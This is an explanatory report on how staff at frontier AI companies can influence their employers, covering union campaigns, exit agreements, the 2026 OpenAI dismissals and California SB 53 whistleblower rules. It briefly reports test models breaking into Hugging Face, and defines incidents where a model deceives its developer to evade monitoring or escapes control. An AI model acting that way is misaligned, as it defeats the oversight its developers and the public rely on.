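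Staff can most clearly claim to have changed a decision in the case of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2025, Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour the AI industry. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections. Leading the Future had said the couple would give another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The money did not arrive, and in June Brockman told staff in a Slack message that there were no plans to give more. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman never announced this publicly.

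Employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and Brockman wrote that he regretted that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". That is good evidence that their complaints mattered. But the payment was already late by then, and *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a wider public backlash that made association with the group a liability. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credits pressure from both inside and outside the company. OpenAI employees also pledged more than $200,000 to that rival, but they announced the pledge in July, so it cannot have caused the decision.

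The decision also changed less than its size suggests. Leading the Future had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Brockman's message ruled out further donations only "at this time". OpenAI adopted no rule against such gifts by its executives. On 1 June the company had published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which its chief strategy officer previewed to staff that day, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). The statement says that employees may donate in a personal capacity and that no outside group represents the company. It adds that OpenAI has given nothing to super PACs and will be transparent if its approach changes.

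That is a promise of disclosure, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. Some staff still found it useful. The researcher Shantanu Jain said that they could now show it to congressional aides. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out that the post left out the role Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, played in setting up the group.

Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation towards working with lawmakers. Curi reports that the company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits. OpenAI says that staff debate the issues, but that its policy ultimately depends on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly capabilities advance. Sources close to the AI companies add that executives were responding to safety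 incidents and growing political hostility, and preferred to shape regulation because some of it looked inevitable.

These explanations are compatible, and the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered. All the pressures rose in the same months, and a safety incident both alarms staff and gives executives their own reasons to change course. A fair test would need a case where staff and the public wanted opposite things, and none of these cases fits. OpenAI can support a bill and still oppose the next one, but if the bill becomes law, the company can't undo it by changing its mind. Staff influence over lobbying may therefore achieve more than influence over donations or contracts, even when it is harder to prove.

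Employees can also make political donations themselves. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the largest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups backing him, while Brockman wanted him to lose. Bores, the assemblymember who complained about AI companies' lobbying, was running for Congress and supported states' right to regulate AI safety. He lost the primary in June. At Anthropic, employees' donations matched their chief executive's politics. Employees don't need management's permission to donate, and they can continue after their jobs are gone. But the sums so far are small. The $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance is less than 1% of what Brockman had already given to the other side.

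### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind's London office are seeking a permanent right to negotiate. On 5 May they asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% had voted in favour, but the voters were DeepMind employees who already belonged to the union's technology branch, so the figure does not measure support across the whole office.

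The campaign grew out of anger that Google had abandoned earlier commitments on weapons and surveillance. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes the CWU as saying that staff want the US and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. Their other demands are more general:

- a commitment not to develop technology whose main purpose is to harm people
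- an independent ethics oversight body
- an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much, partly because Facebook would not accept independent oversight in the contract. Google agreed to an ethics board and a ban on military use, but the board met only once, in 2015, according to Lovely. The founders had unusual leverage because they could choose between two of the world's richest companies, and they got their terms in writing. But after the sale, they worked for the company they would have had to hold to those terms. A new ethics board at DeepMind would need someone outside Google with the power to insist that it meets.

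Within two weeks, Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily. It said it had declined to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday" but would meet them through ACAS, the state-backed conciliation service. This opened a window of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). If talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union.

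On 1 December the unions were still waiting for the decisive vote. Steinhorn reports that the union will negotiate for about 1,200 people if more staff vote yes than no, and that organisers hope for a turnout above half. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a change in the law. Access lets a union sign up members but does not oblige Google to negotiate with it.

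Changes to the recognition rules have helped the campaign. Until April, a union seeking compulsory recognition needed a majority of the votes and the support of at least 40% of everyone in the group it would represent, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). In a group of 1,200, that meant at least 480 votes in favour. The 40% requirement ended on 6 April, so if 500 people vote, 251 votes in favour are now enough. A secret ballot also has the main advantages of a conditional pledge, since managers do not learn how anyone voted and nothing happens unless enough people agree.

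The compulsory route can still be slow or fail. The CWU applied in May 2025 for recognition at one Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the Central Arbitration Committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition.

### What British law allows

Management argues that if the DeepMind union wins recognition, it may bargain only over hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts and technologies staff work on. The law mostly supports management. Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to include more. If they cannot agree on how to negotiate, the Central Arbitration Committee can impose a procedure. A court can make Google follow that procedure, but it cannot make Google concede anything. The union would have to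 use its leverage over pay and hours to get a discussion of ethics.

Another obstacle to an agreement on ethics is section 179 of the same Act, which requires courts to presume that the parties to a collective agreement did not intend it to be legally enforceable, unless it is in writing and expressly says they did. Without such a provision, Google could sign an agreement to create an ethics body, abolish the body a year later and face no claim for breach.

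The right to refuse work is more likely to be enforceable, because courts can treat suitable terms of a collective agreement as part of each employee's own contract. A researcher could then sue even if the union could not. Rules about an individual's duties are suitable, but a promise to maintain an oversight body probably isn't. The right to refuse would protect only people who still have jobs, but an oversight body might constrain Google after automation, so staff should insist, while they can, on the extra sentence needed to make that promise enforceable.

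Compulsory recognition may not last either. After three years the employer can ask to end it, which can lead to a ballot of the remaining workers. By then AI may have replaced most of the people who wanted the union.

British law also makes "research strikes", the covert slowdowns that some staff have discussed, riskier than they look. A union is protected from being sued over industrial action only if it first holds a ballot and gives the employer notice, which would end the secrecy. Union members who act without their union's authorisation generally cannot claim unfair dismissal. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, told Steinhorn that the company could not afford a strike, but that staff were not close to one.

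An open strike must also concern a "trade dispute", broadly one about terms of employment or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the broadcast of a football final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing staff from such broadcasts. In a later House of Lords case, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn every political quarrel into a trade dispute just by asking for a new contract term. Even so, DeepMind staff would have a stronger legal case if they struck for a right to refuse military work than if they struck to end Google's military contracts.

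### What US law allows

Most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, where the National Labor Relations Act protects employees even without a union. Section 7 lets them act together for "mutual aid or protection", so an employer may not dismiss people for jointly demanding better working conditions. In *Eastex v NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court extended this protection to some appeals to lawmakers, but said that an appeal's link to employees' interests as employees can be too weak to qualify. A petition against retaliation for safety reports probably has a strong enough link, but one about the pace of AI development or the conduct of war may not. The Act generally does not protect slowdowns either, so American research strikers could lose their jobs too.

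The Act excludes supervisors, whom section 2(11) defines by their authority to hire, dismiss, assign or responsibly direct other employees using independent judgment. The courts also exclude managers who set company policy. Many elite researchers lead teams, so the Act may not protect the people with the most leverage. Directing AI agents should not make someone a supervisor under the Act's wording, because agents are not employees. Some team leaders could therefore gain protection as agents replace their junior colleagues, though they would be losing their bargaining power at the same time.

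If a majority chooses a union, the employer must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment. It need not agree to anything or bargain over decisions at the core of its business. In *First National Maintenance v NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its operations for economic reasons, although it did have to bargain over the effects on staff. By the same reasoning, an AI company could probably refuse to bargain over whether to accept a Pentagon contract or release a model. A right to decline certain assignments is closer to an ordinary term of employment. So is severance pay for researchers replaced by AI, but that would compensate them without constraining the company.

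In the United States, unlike in Britain, a union can usually enforce a signed agreement in federal court, under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act. A company that voluntarily agreed to an outside safety review would therefore face a penalty for ignoring it while the agreement ran. Such agreements typically last only a few years. When one expires, the employer must keep most ordinary employment terms in place until negotiations reach deadlock, but it can usually drop terms it was never required to bargain over, which would probably include the safety review.

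## Contract terms and dismissals that keep staff silent

Staff who cannot strike or bargain can still describe what they have seen, and this form of leverage will probably last longer than the others. Companies limit it mainly through contracts that employees sign individually, usually when they join or leave.

### How companies buy silence

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to share information the company has not published. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and based entirely on public facts. Someone who has signed both cannot reveal that a model failed a safety test or call the company reckless for releasing it.

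Breaking these promises can be expensive because AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares. The shares vest, meaning they become the employee's own in stages over several years. Vested shares, unlike unvested ones, should be safe when someone leaves, but a contract can let the company cancel them or stop the holder from selling. At an unlisted company, a ban on selling is almost as bad as cancellation, because staff can usually sell only when the company organises a sale.

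Many contracts also send disputes to private arbitration instead of court. Hearings are normally confidential, so colleagues with the same complaint may never learn of the case. Companies can also use arbitration to keep people from speaking publicly. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of public policy, published a critical memoir, the company used an arbitration clause to stop her promoting it, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* When she later appeared on stage in London, she stayed silent whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

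Most US employment is also "at will", which means an employer can dismiss someone at any time for any legal reason, without saying what it is. An employee who suspects retaliation has to show why management acted, often without seeing its internal messages.

A contract clause that no court would enforce can still keep employees silent if they don't know it is unenforceable. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous AI employee who believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Companies generally cannot enforce such agreements against someone who reports a suspected crime to the authorities.

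### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned, and that those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, would not sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

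Kokotajlo had already resigned, so he had no work to withhold, and no court had ruled against the agreement. Publicity was enough to make OpenAI drop the terms because they were hard to defend and it lost almost nothing by giving them up. The same method probably would not win a safeguard that could delay a product. Still, one person's willingness and ability to take the risk freed many others who were unable to take it themselves, and they did not have to act together.

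In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. As Wilson and colleagues describe it, the complaint made three allegations about the company's agreements:

- They contained onerous non-disparagement clauses.
- They made staff give up the rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers.
- They required staff to get consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

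An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing reports to the agency, which pays whistleblowers part of the large fines that result from their information. OpenAI said it had never meant its policy to bar disclosures to regulators. Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* reports that five senators asked Altman for information about the agreements. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

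Securities law was poorly suited to staff who were mainly worried about safety. The complainants argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this logic, employees of a company that had made no such commitments would have no protection for reporting the same danger.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer describes it as general, with few specific protections. Reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI has said it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but Wilson and colleagues note that this may not rule out punishing employees who make them, and that it does not appear to cover Congress.

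### What became of the Right to Warn

In June 2024, soon after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names, according to The Verge. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal. They asked companies to accept four principles.

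Companies have moved furthest on non-disparagement clauses, which the letter asked them not to create or enforce. OpenAI had already dropped its own. In July 2024, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company was removing such clauses from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Both companies acted voluntarily, so neither change stops them from putting the clauses in future contracts.

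The letter also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent body with relevant expertise. Companies have adopted this only in part. OpenAI has published its policy, Anthropic was preparing to publish one in late 2025, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. An internal channel does not reach the independent experts the letter called for. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

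Another principle was that current and former staff should be free to raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets. No frontier developer appears to have put this into its contracts. Some researchers criticise their employers openly and keep their jobs, but they depend on management's tolerance, which can end without notice.

The most demanding principle would stop companies from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. No frontier developer appears to have accepted it in any form. SB 53 protects certain reports to authorities and inside the company, but not disclosures to the press.

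### The dismissals of 2026

In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* quotes her calling the accusation "absolutely false". The timing gives grounds for suspicion but doesn't establish why she was dismissed.

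More is public about the dismissal of three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its test models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI brought in to examine it. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

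OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. After they published a letter on 8 October, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

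Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and says board members and senior executives knew about this work.

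Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she published with Korbak and Balesni, she writes that the executive had given her access for recruiting and that IT failed to remove it when she asked. She writes that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. In the letter, all three also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model.

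In mid-October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported a further explanation, that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for privacy, but they also erase a record that might have cleared the researchers.

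Much of the dispute is about what the rules were. OpenAI says that the three violated "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues reply that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still writing its policies during it. OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing the rules on outside contacts that applied in September. Even if the company had good reasons, other employees who don't know them cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to make this clear.

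The timing made the uncertainty worse. On 12 September, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. Late that month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days later. That sequence is embarrassing for OpenAI, but a company can sincerely support outside evaluation and still dismiss people for breaking rules about it.

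On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also wrote in their letter that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast for models to ship on time.

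Press coverage through October mentions no lawsuit or formal retaliation claim over the January or October dismissals. A claim in private arbitration might not have become public.

Similar dismissals had occurred in 2024, when OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information was involved. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers for feedback. Contact with outside experts was therefore already in dispute, and two years later OpenAI and its staff still disagreed about what contact the company allowed.

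### The company's case for confidentiality

A frontier developer has good reasons to keep some information confidential. Leaked training recipes help its rivals, and some secrets are also dangerous. An account of how a model escaped its test environment could help an attacker. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the company's safeguards. Spying is also a practical concern. Shortly before the reports about the Signal chats, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

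Management also worries that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A rule that protected every disclosure made in the name of safety would be easy to abuse, and companies would probably respond by telling their staff less.

But staff can often report a danger without revealing how the company builds its models. Wilson and colleagues distinguish a safety process, which may be a trade secret, from its results, which may not be. Without describing how the company trained a model, an employee could say that it evaded its monitor in one test out of five and that the company released it anyway.

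Sometimes a worker cannot fully explain a danger without revealing a trade secret. If a new model design makes reasoning harder to monitor, for example, a full explanation has to describe the design. The solution in such cases is to restrict who hears it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects workers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. It may not protect someone who reports a lawful danger, and it does not cover disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR. A contract can protect both kinds of disclosure.

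### Terms to demand

A carve-out is a clause that exempts certain disclosures from a confidentiality agreement. One that takes the company's concerns seriously would allow more detail to recipients who can keep it secret:

- **Public authorities:** staff may disclose anything relevant to a serious risk, including trade secrets, in confidence and without asking permission.
- **Named evaluators:** staff may disclose whatever the evaluator needs to judge the risk, if the evaluator has signed its own confidentiality agreement.
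- **The public:** staff may disclose their concerns and the general result of a safety test, but not code, weights, training methods or instructions for an attack.

The list of evaluators and the approved ways of contacting them should be in writing. This would protect staff and also the company, which would not have to argue about unwritten norms when disciplining someone who bypassed a secure channel. Managers should not be able to remove an evaluator from the list once that evaluator has started an investigation.

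Staff should also demand that the company keep non-disparagement clauses out of every document it asks them to sign, including severance agreements. Otherwise the company can drop the clause from its employment contract and bring it back on an employee's last day, when the employee wants the severance pay and has little left to bargain with.

A term protecting vested equity should stop the company from cancelling shares, buying them back cheaply or excluding the holder from sales open to others. It would not protect unvested shares, so an employee dismissed when half of an $8 million grant has vested would still lose $4 million. Staff could ask for unvested shares to vest too if the company dismisses someone within a year of that person making a safety report and cannot prove an unrelated reason. To prevent abuse, this second term could exclude reports made after the employee learns that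 dismissal is likely.

Finally, staff should be able to take a retaliation claim to court. Contracts need not ban arbitration, which can be faster and cheaper, but they should let the employee choose after the dispute arises, because nobody can judge the value of a public hearing when they start a job. Bills before Congress would bar compulsory arbitration of AI whistleblower claims, but federal law currently overrides most attempts by states to do so. Until federal law changes, only their employer can give most staff this right.

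### Who keeps the protection

None of these terms automatically covers later hires. Even for existing staff, protection depends largely on the form of the promise. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had promised its managers job security through retraining and reassignment, then withdrew the promise. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end an open-ended policy of this kind after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and leaves vested benefits alone. A safety promise in a staff handbook or a blog post is at least as easy to withdraw.

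A signed contract is stronger, but at-will employment weakens it because management can usually tell staff to accept new terms or leave. The table covers the case where each employee has a signed contract with no extra protection against this.

| Term | Staff who already have it | Staff hired later |
|---|---|---|
| No non-disparagement clause | A written release from an old clause is permanent, but the company can ask for a new promise | The company can bring the clause back |
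| Vested equity protected | The term covers all shares already granted under it | New grants can carry different terms |
| Carve-out for reports | The company can demand a narrower one as a condition of staying | The company can leave it out |
| No forced arbitration | The company can demand an arbitration agreement as a condition of staying | The company can require arbitration from the start |

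Researchers with scarce skills can close part of this gap by adding a promise that the company will not dismiss or penalise anyone for refusing to give up the terms. A good time to ask is when the company offers them a new share grant to stay.

Releases and protected shares are worth having even for people who expect to lose their jobs. Many employees would lose their jobs to automation, and those free to speak could describe what they saw and challenge any misleading claims by the company. But their knowledge would quickly become outdated, perhaps within months.

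To protect the people who remain, staff would have to get the company to make the same promise to an outside party. For example, a government that buys AI models could require the supplier to keep the carve-out in every employee's contract for as long as it sells to the government. The company could not remove the term by replacing its staff, although the government could still agree to waive the requirement. A statutory ban on gag clauses avoids that weakness because it applies to both old and new contracts and the parties cannot waive it.

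## California's SB 53: who may report, and what

A statute can protect staff who have no bargaining power, including future hires. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of it covers what AI companies must publish about safety, but it also adds a short chapter to the state's Labor Code that bars companies from punishing certain employees for reporting danger. That chapter builds on an older rule that applies to every industry in California.

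### The older rule

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids an employer to punish an employee for reporting information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" shows a violation of law. The employee may report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They may also testify to a public body holding an inquiry.

This left the gap that the Right to Warn letter's signatories had complained about. Someone who learned in 2025 that a model could help build a weapon, and that their employer planned to release it anyway, might have had no violation to report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies another weakness: Section 1102.5 protects employees but not contractors, whom frontier developers often rely on to test their models.

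### What staff may report now

SB 53 gives staff more violations to report, because it turns several safety practices into legal duties. Under the text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a frontier developer breaks the law if it does any of the following:

- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith
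- releases a new frontier model without a transparency report
- fails to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- fails to follow its own published safety framework, if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

Any employee can report these breaches under section 1102.5, whatever their job.

The new Section 1107.1 applies to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has obeyed every law.

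A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
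- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes danger from information that people can easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A covered employee can report danger from a smaller general-purpose model that is not a frontier model, as long as a frontier developer made it.

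Section 1107.1 covers employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, but exactly who that includes is unclear, and a court may have to decide. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or property damage, and loss of control of a model that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. LawAI argues that, on a broad reading, everyone who works on information security is responsible for the risk of theft. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or just those members who deal with catastrophic risk.

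The list of incidents determines only whose jobs qualify them to report. Those employees may report a danger before it has hurt anyone. Because of a misunderstanding of the list, a table in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, wrongly shows that employees have no protection before harm occurs.

Critics also disagree about how much an employee must know. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that good faith is not enough for protection. LawAI considers "reasonable cause" a standard that favours whistleblowers, and California already used it. An employee who is wrong keeps the protection if the evidence made the belief reasonable. The difficulty is what the employee has to believe, because a tester may be sure that a safeguard has failed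 without knowing whether the failure could injure 30 people or 300. The wording helps a little, since the tester needs reasonable cause to see a material *risk* of more than 50 casualties and does not have to predict them.

### Who may receive a report

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee with power to investigate. They do not have to report internally first. If they call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Reports from covered employees are also exempt from public records requests.

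The law does not expressly protect disclosures to journalists, the public or private evaluators such as METR. Members of Congress might not count as a "federal authority". Anyone outside the safety team who relies on section 1102.5 can report to any government agency, but only about violations of law.

Companies may not adopt, sign or enforce any policy or contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban covers enforcement, gag clauses signed before 2026 cannot block such a report. A clause against criticising the company in public can still be enforceable, because public criticism is not a protected report.

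Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a permanent notice in the workplace, with equivalents for new and remote staff, or by sending a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who should get it, so receiving one is good evidence that the company considered an employee covered. Staff who are unsure whether they are covered could ask for one while they are still hard to replace.

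### What happens after retaliation

Suppose a company, citing poor performance, dismisses a covered researcher three weeks after she reports a danger to the attorney general. She has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The timing helps her show that the report contributed, and good performance reviews would make it hard for the company to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

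This rule helps only if the report qualifies for protection. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed around 1 October, says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. Even if a court accepted his account, SB 53 would probably not protect those conversations, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Reports he made to managers might qualify, but he would have to show that they contributed to his dismissal.

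A covered employee can also ask a court for an injunction while the case continues, for instance to keep their job. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other staff from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal. An injunction helps an employee whose knowledge might be out of date by the time of a trial, but it does not stop the company from releasing the model.

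Employees who win can recover reasonable legal fees, but SB 53 does not specify what else they can recover, and Luskin expects this to cause litigation. Lawyers who advise employers are less pessimistic. In National Law Review's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), they warn companies that staff may seek damages for any harm they suffer. California courts also let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and Luskin thinks many AI staff would do better with that claim because it avoids SB 53's definitions.

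The fine for retaliation is tiny. Section 1102.5 allows up to $10,000 per violation, and an average Anthropic employee costs slightly more than that every three days. Section 1107.1 sets no fine, so it is doubtful whether even that amount applies when a company punishes someone for reporting a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

By contrast, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, fails to publish a required document or ignores its own framework. That penalty doesn't cover retaliation, so a company deciding whether to dismiss a troublesome researcher would worry far more about the researcher's own lawsuit than about a fine. If a court made the company pay for $4 million in unvested shares the researcher had lost, that would cost 400 times the maximum fine for retaliation.

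### Three cases

Suppose a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model gives novices expert-level help with a biological weapon, and her managers plan to release it anyway. Because her job is to assess this kind of risk, section 1107.1 protects her if she reports it to the attorney general, a federal authority or her superiors, whether or not the release would be illegal. The law excludes danger from publicly available information, so her report should explain what help the model gives beyond what a novice could find online. If she gives the results to a newspaper, she probably loses the statutory protection.

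An engineer who maintains the data pipeline sees the results and shares her fear. Assessing the risk is not part of his job, so he is probably not a covered employee. If he reports only that the model is dangerous, neither section clearly protects him. But if the company has announced that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, he may have reasonable cause to believe that it made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Such a statement would violate the law, and section 1102.5 would protect him for reporting it. The same applies if managers skipped a safeguard that the company's framework requires. If the company follows its framework and describes the danger honestly, he has nothing to report under section 1102.5. He should compare the test results with the company's published statements before wording his report.

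A contractor who tests models for the same company discovers that managers have ignored the framework's rule for a release. She has clear evidence of a violation, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee with the same evidence, but the contractor generally has no protection under either section, and the company can end her contract.

A contractor's best argument is that she is really an employee. LawAI thinks this could work for contractors who serve one company full-time on long contracts, and Ganz and Koch agree in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a good lawyer might get some contractors covered by the law. The employers' lawyers note that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers. But she would find out whether the argument works only after losing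 her income.

### The criticisms and the replies

LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 casualties unprecedented, and fears that staff will keep quiet because they can't work out whether a danger meets it. Winshell compared SB 53 with the whistleblower laws for aviation, vehicles and railways, which protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards of any size. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called protecting people who report lawful safety practices a bold new step. This protection is new for California's AI industry, but the older transport laws show that SB 53 could have gone further.

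The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. The rule would also exclude a chatbot that contributed to many unrelated suicides, and the chatbot's conduct would not be one of the three kinds in the definition anyway. A cyberattack directed by a person would also fall outside those three kinds, however large it was.

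Contractors lost their protection in amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before the governor signed the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis lists that change alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The governor's expert group had favoured protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, yet *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented the bill as enacting the group's recommendations.

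Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told Winshell that if too many people qualify, more of them may use the protection unfairly, and that the sponsors took the companies' concern for trade secrets seriously. That concern is reasonable, but excluding contractors is a crude way to address it. The law already covers only reports made to authorities or to people inside the company, and a contractor who reports to the attorney general puts trade secrets at no more risk than an employee who does. The better argument for the amendments is political. The governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill a year earlier, and passing a narrow law would protect more people than having another bill vetoed.

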